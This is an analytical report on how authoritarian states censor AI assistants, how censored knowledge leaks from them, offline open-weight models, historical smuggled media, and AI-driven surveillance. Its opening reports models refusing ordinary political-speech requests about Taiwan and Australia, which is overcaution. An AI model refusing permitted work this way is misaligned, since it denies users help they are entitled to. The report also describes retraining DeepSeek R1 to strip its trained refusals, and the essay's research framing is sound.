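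Local law does not fully explain the models' refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, which protects political speech, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject because China claims the island. Concern for users' safety could also play a part. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive ones. Such a warning makes sense for someone in Riyadh, but the models also refused requests from Australia, where users don't face the same danger.

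After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The result is statistically significant but imprecise, with a plausible range from 2.75 to 27, because it rests on only ten places, which the Board chose deliberately. But Grok shows that developers can avoid such refusals.

Democratic governments are also taking an interest in what AI assistants say. In July, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy against companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the fear of such secret training speculative but the Board's finding a real problem. A rule against slanted answers would also give officials some say over which answers count as slanted.

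### How much still gets out

This evidence may mean that censorship is now built into the product, so people encounter it wherever they use the assistant. The opposite view is that assistants leak censored information because their training data includes material they are not allowed to output. When China's rules were new, Ben Dubow argued in an article for CEPA that authoritarian governments would find generative AI harder to control than search engines, because it is trained on internet content that comes mostly from democratic countries.

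The best evidence of leaks comes from comparing languages. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered sensitive questions factually in English refused or gave slanted answers in Chinese. GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, answered all 32 questions accurately in English, including provocative ones about the Tiananmen massacre, but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong in Chinese. The model had the knowledge, but whether it used it depended on the language of the question. Pan and Xu found a smaller effect of language, perhaps because they averaged over more questions and tested different models.

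How much censored information reaches users therefore depends on where the state intervenes. A filter or later training leaves the knowledge in the model, and a user may reach it by switching languages or rephrasing. Neither method can bring out information that was never in the training data. Chinese developers seem to rely mostly on filters and later training, probably because a model trained only on approved text would be worse at other tasks.

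But a leak helps only the people who look for it. Chen and Yang's students had free access to the uncensored internet, and many never used it. Most people in China will ask in Chinese and accept the first reply. Pan and Xu similarly note that someone who already knows about Tiananmen may ask about it just to test the assistant, while someone who asks out of curiosity learns nothing. Real users probably also find fewer leaks than these studies suggest, because Pan and Xu queried the models directly, without the consumer apps that can add filters, delete conversations and perhaps suspend accounts.

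The controls hide most forbidden subjects from ordinary users but, like VPN blocking, work much less well against determined ones.

### A substitute whose gaps are hard to see

A good domestic assistant helps a state in some of the same ways as cheap Chinese cable television or the Russian messenger Max, because fewer people look for the foreign version. ChinaTalk's early assessment, *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, found that leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. Iran's state television, by contrast, lost viewers to satellite because it was dull. Russia's substitutes are weaker than China's, but Moscow already wants to export them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026).

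State influence can be harder to notice in an AI assistant's answers than in radio or television. Soviet listeners could hear the jamming, and viewers of state television all see the same bulletin, which they can compare with a foreign one. An assistant answers each question privately, and its answer can look complete even when it leaves something out.

Pan and Xu found three kinds of wrong answer in the Chinese models. Some answers disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, as when a model asked about internet censorship wrote that the government manages the internet according to law and did not mention the Great Firewall. Others made up facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology.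 This may have been an ordinary error, since models also make up facts about subjects they know little about, but either way a user who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt the answer.

Outside researchers can examine an assistant more easily than they can examine a newsroom. They can ask it the same question a hundred times, in several languages, and publish the results. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law or a government request has shaped an answer. Chinese companies are unlikely to do this while their regulator requires them to omit information.

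User counts cannot detect this kind of control. When Star TV dropped BBC news from its signal to China, viewers could keep watching its other channels, so a count of dishes would have missed the change. An assistant could likewise keep all its users after it stopped answering questions that trouble the state. The start of such control is easier to date. China's rules on answers took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. Russia's test is planned for March 2027, four years and three months after the release.

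## Models that run without a connection

A company can change the filter on its online assistant overnight, and a government can cut the connection to a foreign one, but neither can alter a model already copied onto a laptop. A free program such as LM Studio can load an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on the user's own machine. The questions and answers stay on that machine, so a censor has no traffic to inspect and the supplier has no account to close.

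A model that runs offline needs a connection only for the first download. A state can block the websites that distribute the files, but one person with a VPN can download a model and pass it on by memory stick, and every copy works as well as the original. After that, the state can only search devices, punish users or offer something better.

### How much memory a model needs

The size of the file depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the computer uses to store each one. There are eight bits in a byte, so:

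memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish models at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. Users shrink the file by rounding each parameter to fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits the same model needs 8 × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 GB. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) ran a model of this size, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and reported that it used between 4 and 5 GB, depending on the length of the prompt.

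The formula slightly underestimates the size of compressed files. For a 27-billion-parameter model, it gives 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen3.6-27B* that the actual files were 55.6 GB and 16.8 GB. The smaller file uses about 5 bits per parameter because "4-bit" formats store some parameters more precisely.

| Model | Billions of parameters | Memory at about 4 bits | Runs on |
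|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 | 2.3 GB in use | A recent phone |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 6.9 GB in use | A top-end phone or an ordinary laptop |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 17 GB file | An expensive laptop |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 2,400 | About 1,200 GB by the formula | Data-centre hardware |

### What a model of that size can do

*Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared 41 compressed models, 33 of which ran on an iPhone 17 Pro. LFM2.5-2.6B read a prompt of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of words) and wrote a 256-token reply in eight seconds. It also solved more than 90 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems.

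Small models are much worse at remembering facts, which people living under censorship are likely to want. The best score on the factual test was 15 percent. Some small models often decline when they don't know. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that MiniCPM5-2B attempted only 29 percent of the factual questions and got 8 percent right. But when one version of Qwen3.5 9B failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 99 percent of the time and declined only 1 percent of the time. Someone who asked it about a forgotten protest could easily get a confident but false answer, with no connection to check it.

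Models that run on laptops are far better. In August 2026 Willison ran Qwen3.8 27B on a laptop with 128 GB of memory, and it wrote a working web tool offline. He thought it would have competed with the best commercial models of a year earlier (Willison (2026), *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*). But it generated only 15 to 30 tokens a second, compared with 74 for one of OpenAI's hosted models, and on its default setting it spent 21 minutes on a single drawing.

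His estimate of a year fits the other evidence. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer, because developers tune small models to particular tests more often than they do larger ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that models small enough to run on a laptop matched the leading scores from less than a year earlier.

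The largest open-weight models are closer to the best online ones. Since January 2026 they have trailed by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Public tests may overstate their abilities. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. But few people own a machine with 1,200 GB of memory, so most households have to choose among the smaller models.

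### Typescripts, hard drives and memory cards

Governments faced forbidden material passed by hand long before there were AI models to copy. In the Soviet Union, readers typed banned texts with carbon paper and gave the copies to friends, who typed more. Russians called this samizdat, or self-publishing. If a typist makes six copies and each recipient does the same, the third round alone produces 216.

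Nobody counted the readers of samizdat, but in December 1970 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told the Party's Central Committee that more than 400 political, economic and philosophical works had appeared in it since 1965. His officers had identified about 300 people who produced such material. He reported that the KGB was prosecuting some of them and taking "prophylactic measures" with people under their influence (Bukovsky Archive, *Changes in samizdat*, 2016).

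The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a typewritten bulletin that recorded arrests and trials, first appeared on 30 April 1968. By 11 June the KGB was already reporting on its distributors, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *The changing nature of samizdat*. After Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to Moscow, *Time* counted 27 issues despite frequent KGB efforts to stop the bulletin, and 63 had appeared by the time arrests ended it in the early 1980s. A Catholic counterpart in Lithuania published 81 issues between 1972 and 1989.

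Cuba's *paquete semanal*, or weekly package, reached far more people. Each week three studios in Havana compile about a terabyte of films, series, music, apps and news, along with offline copies of websites such as Wikipedia. Couriers carry it around the country on hard drives, and customers pay a few dollars. *El Paquete Semanal*, by Dye, Nemer and colleagues, draws on interviews with 53 people in Havana, dates the package's start to about 2011 and puts its audience at about three million. Pulitzer Center's *Cuba* (2017) dates the start to 2008 and puts the audience at about half the population, or some 5.5 million people.

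Cuban authorities raided illegal satellite-television networks but left the package alone. In October 2015 a former culture minister, Abel Prieto, said banning it would not be "intelligent". The compilers made the package easy to tolerate by leaving out politics, religion and pornography. One of them told Dye and colleagues that he checked for "anti-government stuff" before passing the files on. The state also launched its own version, which largely failed, according to a bibliography at American University.

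In August 2024 CiberCuba's *Goodbye to the weekly package?* suggested that a new list of 125 forbidden private activities might end the trade in the package. An official then said that distributing it was not banned, OnCuba News reported. By then the trade had lasted at least thirteen years. A model of 8 billion parameters would take up less than half a percent of one week's package, but compilers who depend on official tolerance would probably avoid one that gives uncensored answers about the government.

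#### North Korea searches the device

Since 2016 a campaign by the Human Rights Foundation has sent more than 140,000 USB drives and memory cards into North Korea, according to NK Insider's *Communication Technologies for Engaging Citizens in North Korea* (2026). Brokers carry them over the border, and activists send others by balloon or river. The drives and cards hold South Korean dramas, foreign news and defectors' memoirs. USIP's *The Need for a New U.S. Information Strategy for North Korea* (2019) reports that most North Koreans had directly encountered some outside information by the time foreigners first tried to measure their exposure, though some of it had reached them by radio and disc.

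Drives replaced discs partly because of police raids. Officers used to cut the power before entering, which trapped the disc in the player, but a viewer can pull out a drive and hide it (Daily NK's *SD cards and USBs completely replace discs for contraband media consumption*).

North Korea's strongest countermeasure is the smartphone itself, which checks each file for a digital signature and deletes any the state has not approved. It also takes screenshots that the owner can't delete, every five minutes according to Fortune (2025). Police stop pedestrians to look through phones and drives, and they search homes. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea arrests three merchants for selling smuggled memory cards* describes arrests in the border city of Hyesan. Punishments for foreign media go as far as public execution, according to the refugee charity Liberty in North Korea. Young people still watch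 it, Daily NK reports, and some know how to override the signature check.

NK Insider concludes that no existing technology gives ordinary North Koreans secure two-way communication with people abroad. The latest detectors can reportedly locate a phone signal to within five metres within three minutes. A storage drive emits no signal, so the only risk to its owner comes from possessing it.

Unlike a drive full of films, an offline assistant can answer questions, and its user doesn't have to transmit anything. But a North Korean phone would not open the model file, so a user there would also need a smuggled phone or an unmonitored computer.

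### Whose answers the file contains

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro as the top three in April. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), by August two other Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do much of the programming work that companies pay American suppliers for.

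A downloaded model runs without the filters on its maker's servers, but it keeps any refusals that came from training. DeepSeek still refused many questions when Pan and Xu queried it without the consumer app.

But the owner of a model file can train it further, and outside groups have done so. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. In the company's own tests, the model answered them and reasoned about as well as before. Academic researchers later tested a smaller version and found that the retraining held at full precision, but that some of the refusals returned after they compressed the model. Home users nearly always compress their models, so tests of the uncompressed version may not show how their copies behave.

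Choosing a model from another country is simpler, and at laptop size it sacrifices little performance. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* scores Qwen3.8 27B at 303 with its highest reasoning setting and 262 with reasoning off, compared with 267 for Meta's Muse Glimmer and 254 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. American models also have gaps, as the Oversight Board found when it asked for political flyers and limericks.

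Russians who choose a domestic model often get one built on a Chinese model. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that the models T-Bank and MTS built on Qwen fall well outside the top ten in Russian-language rankings. Beijing's rules mainly protect the Chinese authorities, so unmodified Qwen may be more candid about Vladimir Putin than Sber's GigaChat. This is a guess, because Qwen was also among the models that most often generated their own refusals to discuss political figures.

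### What the user still lacks

An offline model has no information about events after its training data ends. It can explain how elections work but can't report last night's arrests, so it can't replace a Telegram channel or a foreign radio station. But it can work on text that somebody supplies. Willison found that Qwen3-8B could summarize short articles, and a satellite file service such as Toosheh could deliver articles during a shutdown.

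Cost also excludes many people. The phone in the tests was one of Apple's most expensive, and cheap phones can run only the smallest models, which store the least information.

A government can also interfere with the programs that run models. Apple has removed VPNs from its Russian app store and foreign messengers from its Chinese one, and governments could order it to remove apps that run models too. iPhone owners would have few other ways to install them, while laptop owners could copy the program along with the model. Russia already makes manufacturers preinstall the messenger Max, so it has some control over what new phones contain, but far less than North Korea, which controls which files phones can open.

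Legal risk varies just as much. Russia's AI law covers many models that run on a phone, but it doesn't forbid Russians to use them. If a government did ban them, its police would have to search computers one at a time. They might find records of past conversations as well as the model file, since programs like LM Studio can save them.

### A different class of cases

A state can block online assistants at the border, as it can websites and messengers, but it has to find downloaded models one by one, like typescripts and memory cards.

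Samizdat circulated as political writing from 1965 until at least 1989, the package from about 2011 until at least 2024, and the drives of the North Korean campaign from 2016 to 2026. Together these make 47 case-years with no clear suppression. Adding them to the 184 case-years of the older technologies lowers the estimated chance of suppression within five years from 5 percent to about 4 percent. The 47 case-years alone are compatible with a chance as high as 28 percent, because three cases are too few for a precise estimate.

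They are also weaker evidence than the older cases. Nobody measured the samizdat or North Korean audience, so either could have halved without anyone noticing. People are also more likely to remember smuggling that lasted than smuggling the police stopped early. Only one of the three had a known mass audience, and the state tolerated it.

A downloaded model is probably harder to suppress than an online assistant, but the base rate of 5 to 15 percent comes from technologies that already had a mass audience. No count exists of the people who run models at home in China, Russia or Iran. They are probably few, like Tor's users, because running a model takes money and technical skill. Couriers delivered the package to the homes of millions of Cubans who could not have compiled it themselves. Offline models would need similar help to reach a mass audience, perhaps from one skilled person who installs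 them for relatives and neighbours, as some Russians already do with private VPN servers.

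## Whether AI helps the censor more than the citizen

A citizen can use an offline model to summarize a smuggled article, and a police department can use a similar model to sort a million posts. Shortwave radio, VPNs and messengers carried information, but people did most of the work of blocking them and evading the blocks. AI can do some of this work for both sides, so it may change how fast each adapts to the other.

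The tests of Tor bridges in China in 2016 show what a change of speed can do. A new batch of bridges stayed open for 13 days on average, and for each batch there were about 34 days when none of the new bridges worked. The share of time when users can connect depends on both delays:

share of time open = days until the block ÷ (days until the block + days until the next workaround)

For Tor, the censor's delay was 28 percent (13 ÷ 47) of the censor's and developers' combined delay. If AI halved both delays, the share would still be 28 percent. Halving only the censor's delay would lower it to 16 percent, and halving only the developers' delay would raise it to 43 percent.

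### Sorting posts by meaning

Older censorship software searched for forbidden words, so people used substitutes. In Chinese, "harmonize", a euphemism for censoring, sounds like "river crab", so users got past the filter by writing about river crabs. According to *AI in an iron grip*, a survey by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, companies employed thousands of people to catch such tricks. A language model processes the whole passage, so it can often detect when "river crab" refers to censorship.

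A leak in 2025 exposed this kind of sorting. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found hundreds of gigabytes of articles on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. According to China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, each article came with the same instruction for a language model to act as a careful annotator and put the article into one of 38 categories, for use in "public opinion monitoring services". Three categories had the highest priority: military matters, current affairs, and social developments, which include emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods. When the researchers gave the instruction and an article to Baidu's Ernie Bot, it returned a category in a format that other software can read.

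The leaked dataset held 133,000 items, Global Voices reports. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, thinks a model trained on such instructions would make control more efficient and fine-grained. But the leak proves only that someone was using a language model to sort text by subject. Nobody has established whether Baidu, a client or a regulator wrote the categories, and the published instruction contains no command to delete anything.

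There is better evidence that AI censorship is routine. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship systems to smaller companies, which by law must police their own users. Baidu's system divides uploads into high-risk and standard queues. Human reviewers decide the hard cases, such as satire and coded language, and Baidu trains the system further on their decisions. The Chinese state is also paying for models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, languages in which commercial models are too weak to monitor speech well. The Human Rights Foundation, which sends memory cards into North Korea, funded the report.

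AI hasn't replaced human censors in China. Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers and found that employers still wanted "political acumen", usually for 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). *AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) compared a leading Chinese company's automated system with the decisions of human censors and found a notable gap. The system was strongest at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale.

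It is also unclear whether AI has made censorship cheaper. Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion, and says nobody knows whether AI has reduced the total. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex (*Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*), Jennifer Pan, who tested the Chinese models' answers with Xu Xu, argues that models that help a government sort posts also help everyone write more of them, which gives the government more to sort.

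Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, also describes how fast the system can react. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese users joked about it, officials suppressed the discussion, and a private WeChat message about immortality never reached its recipient. The episode doesn't show that AI made the censors faster. Few lists of forbidden words would have covered the topic in advance, but a person can add a phrase to one within minutes.

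### Questions as evidence, and propaganda by machine

An assistant also gives the state more to read than a search engine does, because a person may type a whole account of a quarrel with a local official instead of a few words. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that Chinese rules require generative AI services to verify their users' identities, so a company could connect such a conversation with a name. Baidu says it has cooperated with the police in more than 100 criminal cases. These involved fraud and cybercrime, but the police could use the same arrangement to obtain users' political questions.

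The clearest example of what an AI supplier can see comes from OpenAI, an American company. In February 2026, The Insider reports, OpenAI blocked a Chinese user who had tried to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister. Investigators read the user's prompts, found a hashtag in them and traced it to posts already online. OpenAI was exposing propaganda, but a company in a censoring state could read a dissident's questions just as easily. This evidence is indirect, because it doesn't show that any government does this.

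In the same case, the user had asked ChatGPT for templates for hostile comments and for complaints to Japanese politicians, and the network behind the campaign also used Chinese models. Yet the network still involved hundreds of employees and thousands of automated accounts. Margaret Roberts, whom Truex interviewed with Pan, expects governments to use AI to bury unwelcome news under large amounts of other material, a tactic called flooding.

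Roberts thinks AI may write more persuasively than people do. Pan is less worried. She accepts that models have changed voting intentions in experiments, but doubts this would carry over to a real election, where many parties use the same tools and voters have limited attention. Her argument is weaker for restrictive states, where the government can silence the other parties.

### Does police AI reduce unrest?

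The most careful measurement of AI's value to an autocracy concerns facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, an economics paper with the same main title as Cao and colleagues' study, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy the technology, and whether it then reduces unrest.

"AI-tocracy" uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. From 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts, it identifies 28,023 that public security bodies signed with facial-recognition firms. It compares prefectures, the administrative areas below the province, in each three-month period.

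Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures usually vary), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. A booming local economy might cause both, so the economists repeated the analysis using only unrest predicted from the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, but it gives police no separate reason to buy cameras. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

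Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore looked at how strongly weather that favours unrest affected places with different amounts of police AI:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − (0.23 × police AI already bought)

Unrest and AI are both measured in standard deviations from the average prefecture. The effect is 0.92 in an average prefecture and 0.69, a quarter lower, in one where AI is one standard deviation above average. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without facial recognition made no difference.

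The estimated reduction of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no reduction to about a half. Prefectures that bought more AI may also have differed in unmeasured ways, although AI bought by non-police bodies such as schools and hospitals had no clear effect. Only about a quarter of the recorded episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues say that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI. Still, the study is good evidence that AI helped the police somewhat, and it shows that they reacted within months.

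Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. Firms that won a first police contract following local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. They were also three times as likely to start exporting. Weaker states may therefore be able to buy abilities they could not develop.

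Buying the technology doesn't guarantee that it works. The Insider reports that only about 7 percent of Russia's 15 million surveillance cameras were connected to AI in May 2026. Russia's security service, the FSB, also paid a company in Kazan for a system called Spider, meant to read the media, pick out activists and forecast protests. The FSB suspended the project after the developers could not make it work. Technical experts told The Insider that the regulator's internet filters lack the computing power to run complex models on live traffic, though officials can analyse recorded traffic later.

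#### Finding a known face and predicting a rebel

Facial recognition works best when the police already know whom they want. Belarus has run neural networks over old footage of its 2020 and 2021 protests, and police have arrested people years after they marched. Predicting who will cause trouble is much harder because few people do. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99 percent accurate in a population where one person in ten thousand is a real threat. In a city of ten million, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 real threats and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be right.

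They argue that a government cannot avoid either creating grievances by flagging more people or missing opponents by flagging fewer. Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women without headscarves, but women kept defying the rule. The cameras also did not stop millions of people from joining the protests of January 2026, which the regime survived by using extreme violence.

Pan's work on China weakens this argument. Officials there are blamed so heavily for missing a threat that they accept many false alarms. A system with a hundred false alarms for every real one might suit them, as long as the innocent people it affects are too few or too isolated to protest together. The people affected by the COVID lockdowns were numerous and connected enough to do so.

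### Help that people ask for, and answers they did not ask for

Citizens can use the same abilities. An assistant can translate a foreign report, summarize a long one and help someone write a complaint in official language. Roberts suggests that it could also do some of the work of the civil-society groups China has suppressed, such as searching thousands of government documents for evidence to use in court against a local authority. For developers, the most direct use is finding ways around a block, which the CircumVolve study has tried to automate with language models.

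All this helps people who already want something. The experiment with Beijing students suggested that most people don't look for censored news even when access is free. An assistant might get around this through incidental exposure, in which people come across information while doing something else. Ben Dubow made this case in the CEPA article that predicted trouble for authoritarian censors. He argues that people go to a search engine for something specific and use social media mostly as a distraction, but an assistant helps with everyday tasks and earns trust. If it then mentions the Tiananmen massacre or calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine a war, he expects people to listen.

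How often this would happen depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that someone asks an assistant five questions a day and that one answer in a thousand mentions something the state forbids. That person would see about two such answers a year (5 × 365 ÷ 1,000 = 1.8). A million users would see 1.8 million, which is more than the readership most banned newspapers could expect. But two such answers a year is far less exposure than the Beijing students got, and their views changed only after they had begun to read foreign news regularly.

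The argument also assumes that the assistant is uncensored, but most people in China use domestic assistants. When Pan asked DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, it deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket prices, so she saw the censorship but learned nothing forbidden. Such deletions may annoy people who had no interest in politics, and Roberts has found that visible censorship is the kind most likely to backfire.

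Incidental exposure may now help the Chinese state more than it hurts it. Global Voices reports that Baidu and the social network Weibo have built DeepSeek into their search, so people who never chose to consult an assistant may get an official account of an event with their results. Dubow's mechanism is more likely to work in Russia, because many Russians still use foreign models. But American AI companies are closing Russian accounts, and their models sometimes refuse political requests about restrictive countries.

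The voter experiments that Pan discusses tested deliberate persuasion during election campaigns, so they cannot show whether answers people did not seek change political beliefs under censorship. Researchers could test this directly by giving some people in a restrictive state an uncensored assistant for work or study and others a censored one, encouraging neither group to read the news, and comparing what the groups know and believe months later.

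### Whether censorship spoils the censor's own AI

Some scholars think repression damages the AI tools that repressive governments need. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, challenged the common view that China's huge stores of data would give it the advantage in AI. Officials distort figures that affect their careers, and people who fear punishment hide their opinions. A model trained on such data repeats the errors, and an autocracy has few critics who are free to point them out. Its rulers may then become more confident and less well informed.

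The political scientist Eddie Yang, a different researcher from David Yang, tested part of this idea. His *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which the more a state represses its people, the less its AI can learn from them. Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes how Yang used ten million Weibo posts and a Chinese company's own software for rating political sensitivity. Because people had censored themselves, the posts contained few examples of open dissent, and software trained on them was bad at recognizing it. Adding more posts from China hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote freely, improved accuracy significantly.

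Censors can therefore correct some of the damage with data from freer countries. Law thinks this has limits, because the slang and wordplay on Weibo differ from the way people write abroad. He advises Chinese people on foreign platforms to write plainly, so that censors get fewer examples of coded language to train on.

Pan and Roberts both say that today's Chinese models perform very well on most tasks, and the leading open-weight models are Chinese. This seems to refute the whole argument. It partly answers Yang, because developers train large models on much of the world's text and suppress the unwelcome answers afterwards. A model that contains the facts about Tiananmen can reveal them to curious users, but it can also recognize a veiled reference to them in somebody else's post, which probably helps the censor.

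Two parts of the argument still hold. In a crisis, people use slogans and symbols that no model has seen. During the protests against COVID lockdowns in November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for software to recognize. Even a better model can analyze only what people write, so rulers cannot use it to learn what frightened citizens keep to themselves. People might reveal more in questions to an assistant, because they may feel the questions are private, but they will become more careful if they learn that officials read them.

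### Why neither side wins in advance

Pan herself thinks no new technology favours citizens or governments in advance. Social media helped people coordinate during the Arab Spring, when commentators called it a liberation technology, but lasting democracy did not follow. Its permanent effect was to lower the cost of publishing. She expects AI to bring that cost close to zero, and how governments and citizens will respond is still unknown. She also points out that China had mass surveillance and was detaining people preventively before generative AI existed, so the useful question is whether AI makes these practices more efficient or lets more governments adopt them.

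Roberts agrees with most of this but thinks censors currently have an advantage. AI users now depend on a few companies, as television viewers before cable depended on a few channels that governments could easily influence. China can block foreign models and control domestic ones. Pan replies that people can retrain China's open-weight models. Roberts is probably right about most users as long as they use the companies' own apps.

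Pan is right that the outcome isn't fixed, but the evidence so far is better for the censor. Part of the reason is that it is easier to collect. Police forces sign contracts that economists can count, while people who use AI to evade censorship try not to be noticed. Better measurements are possible:

| Measurement | Sign that the censor is gaining | Sign that the citizen is gaining |
|---|---|---|
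| Time from a new slogan to its removal during a crisis | Falls to what it is on an ordinary day | Stays longer than the time people need to gather |
| Human reviewers per million posts | Falls while coded criticism becomes rarer | Rises as people invent new codes |
| Share of time that new workarounds stay open | Falls below the 28 percent in the Tor tests | Rises above it |
| How much one standard deviation more police AI weakens the effect of favourable weather on unrest | By more than the quarter that Beraja and colleagues estimated | By less, or only until people adapt |
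| Political knowledge of people given an uncensored assistant for everyday work | The same as in a group with a censored one | Higher months later |

These measurements could conflict. Automatic sorting might remove most criticism on ordinary days and still fail in the first hours of a protest, when a government needs it most. The time it takes to remove a new slogan during a crisis is therefore the most informative of the five. Researchers could measure it by saving posts every few minutes and checking which ones disappear.
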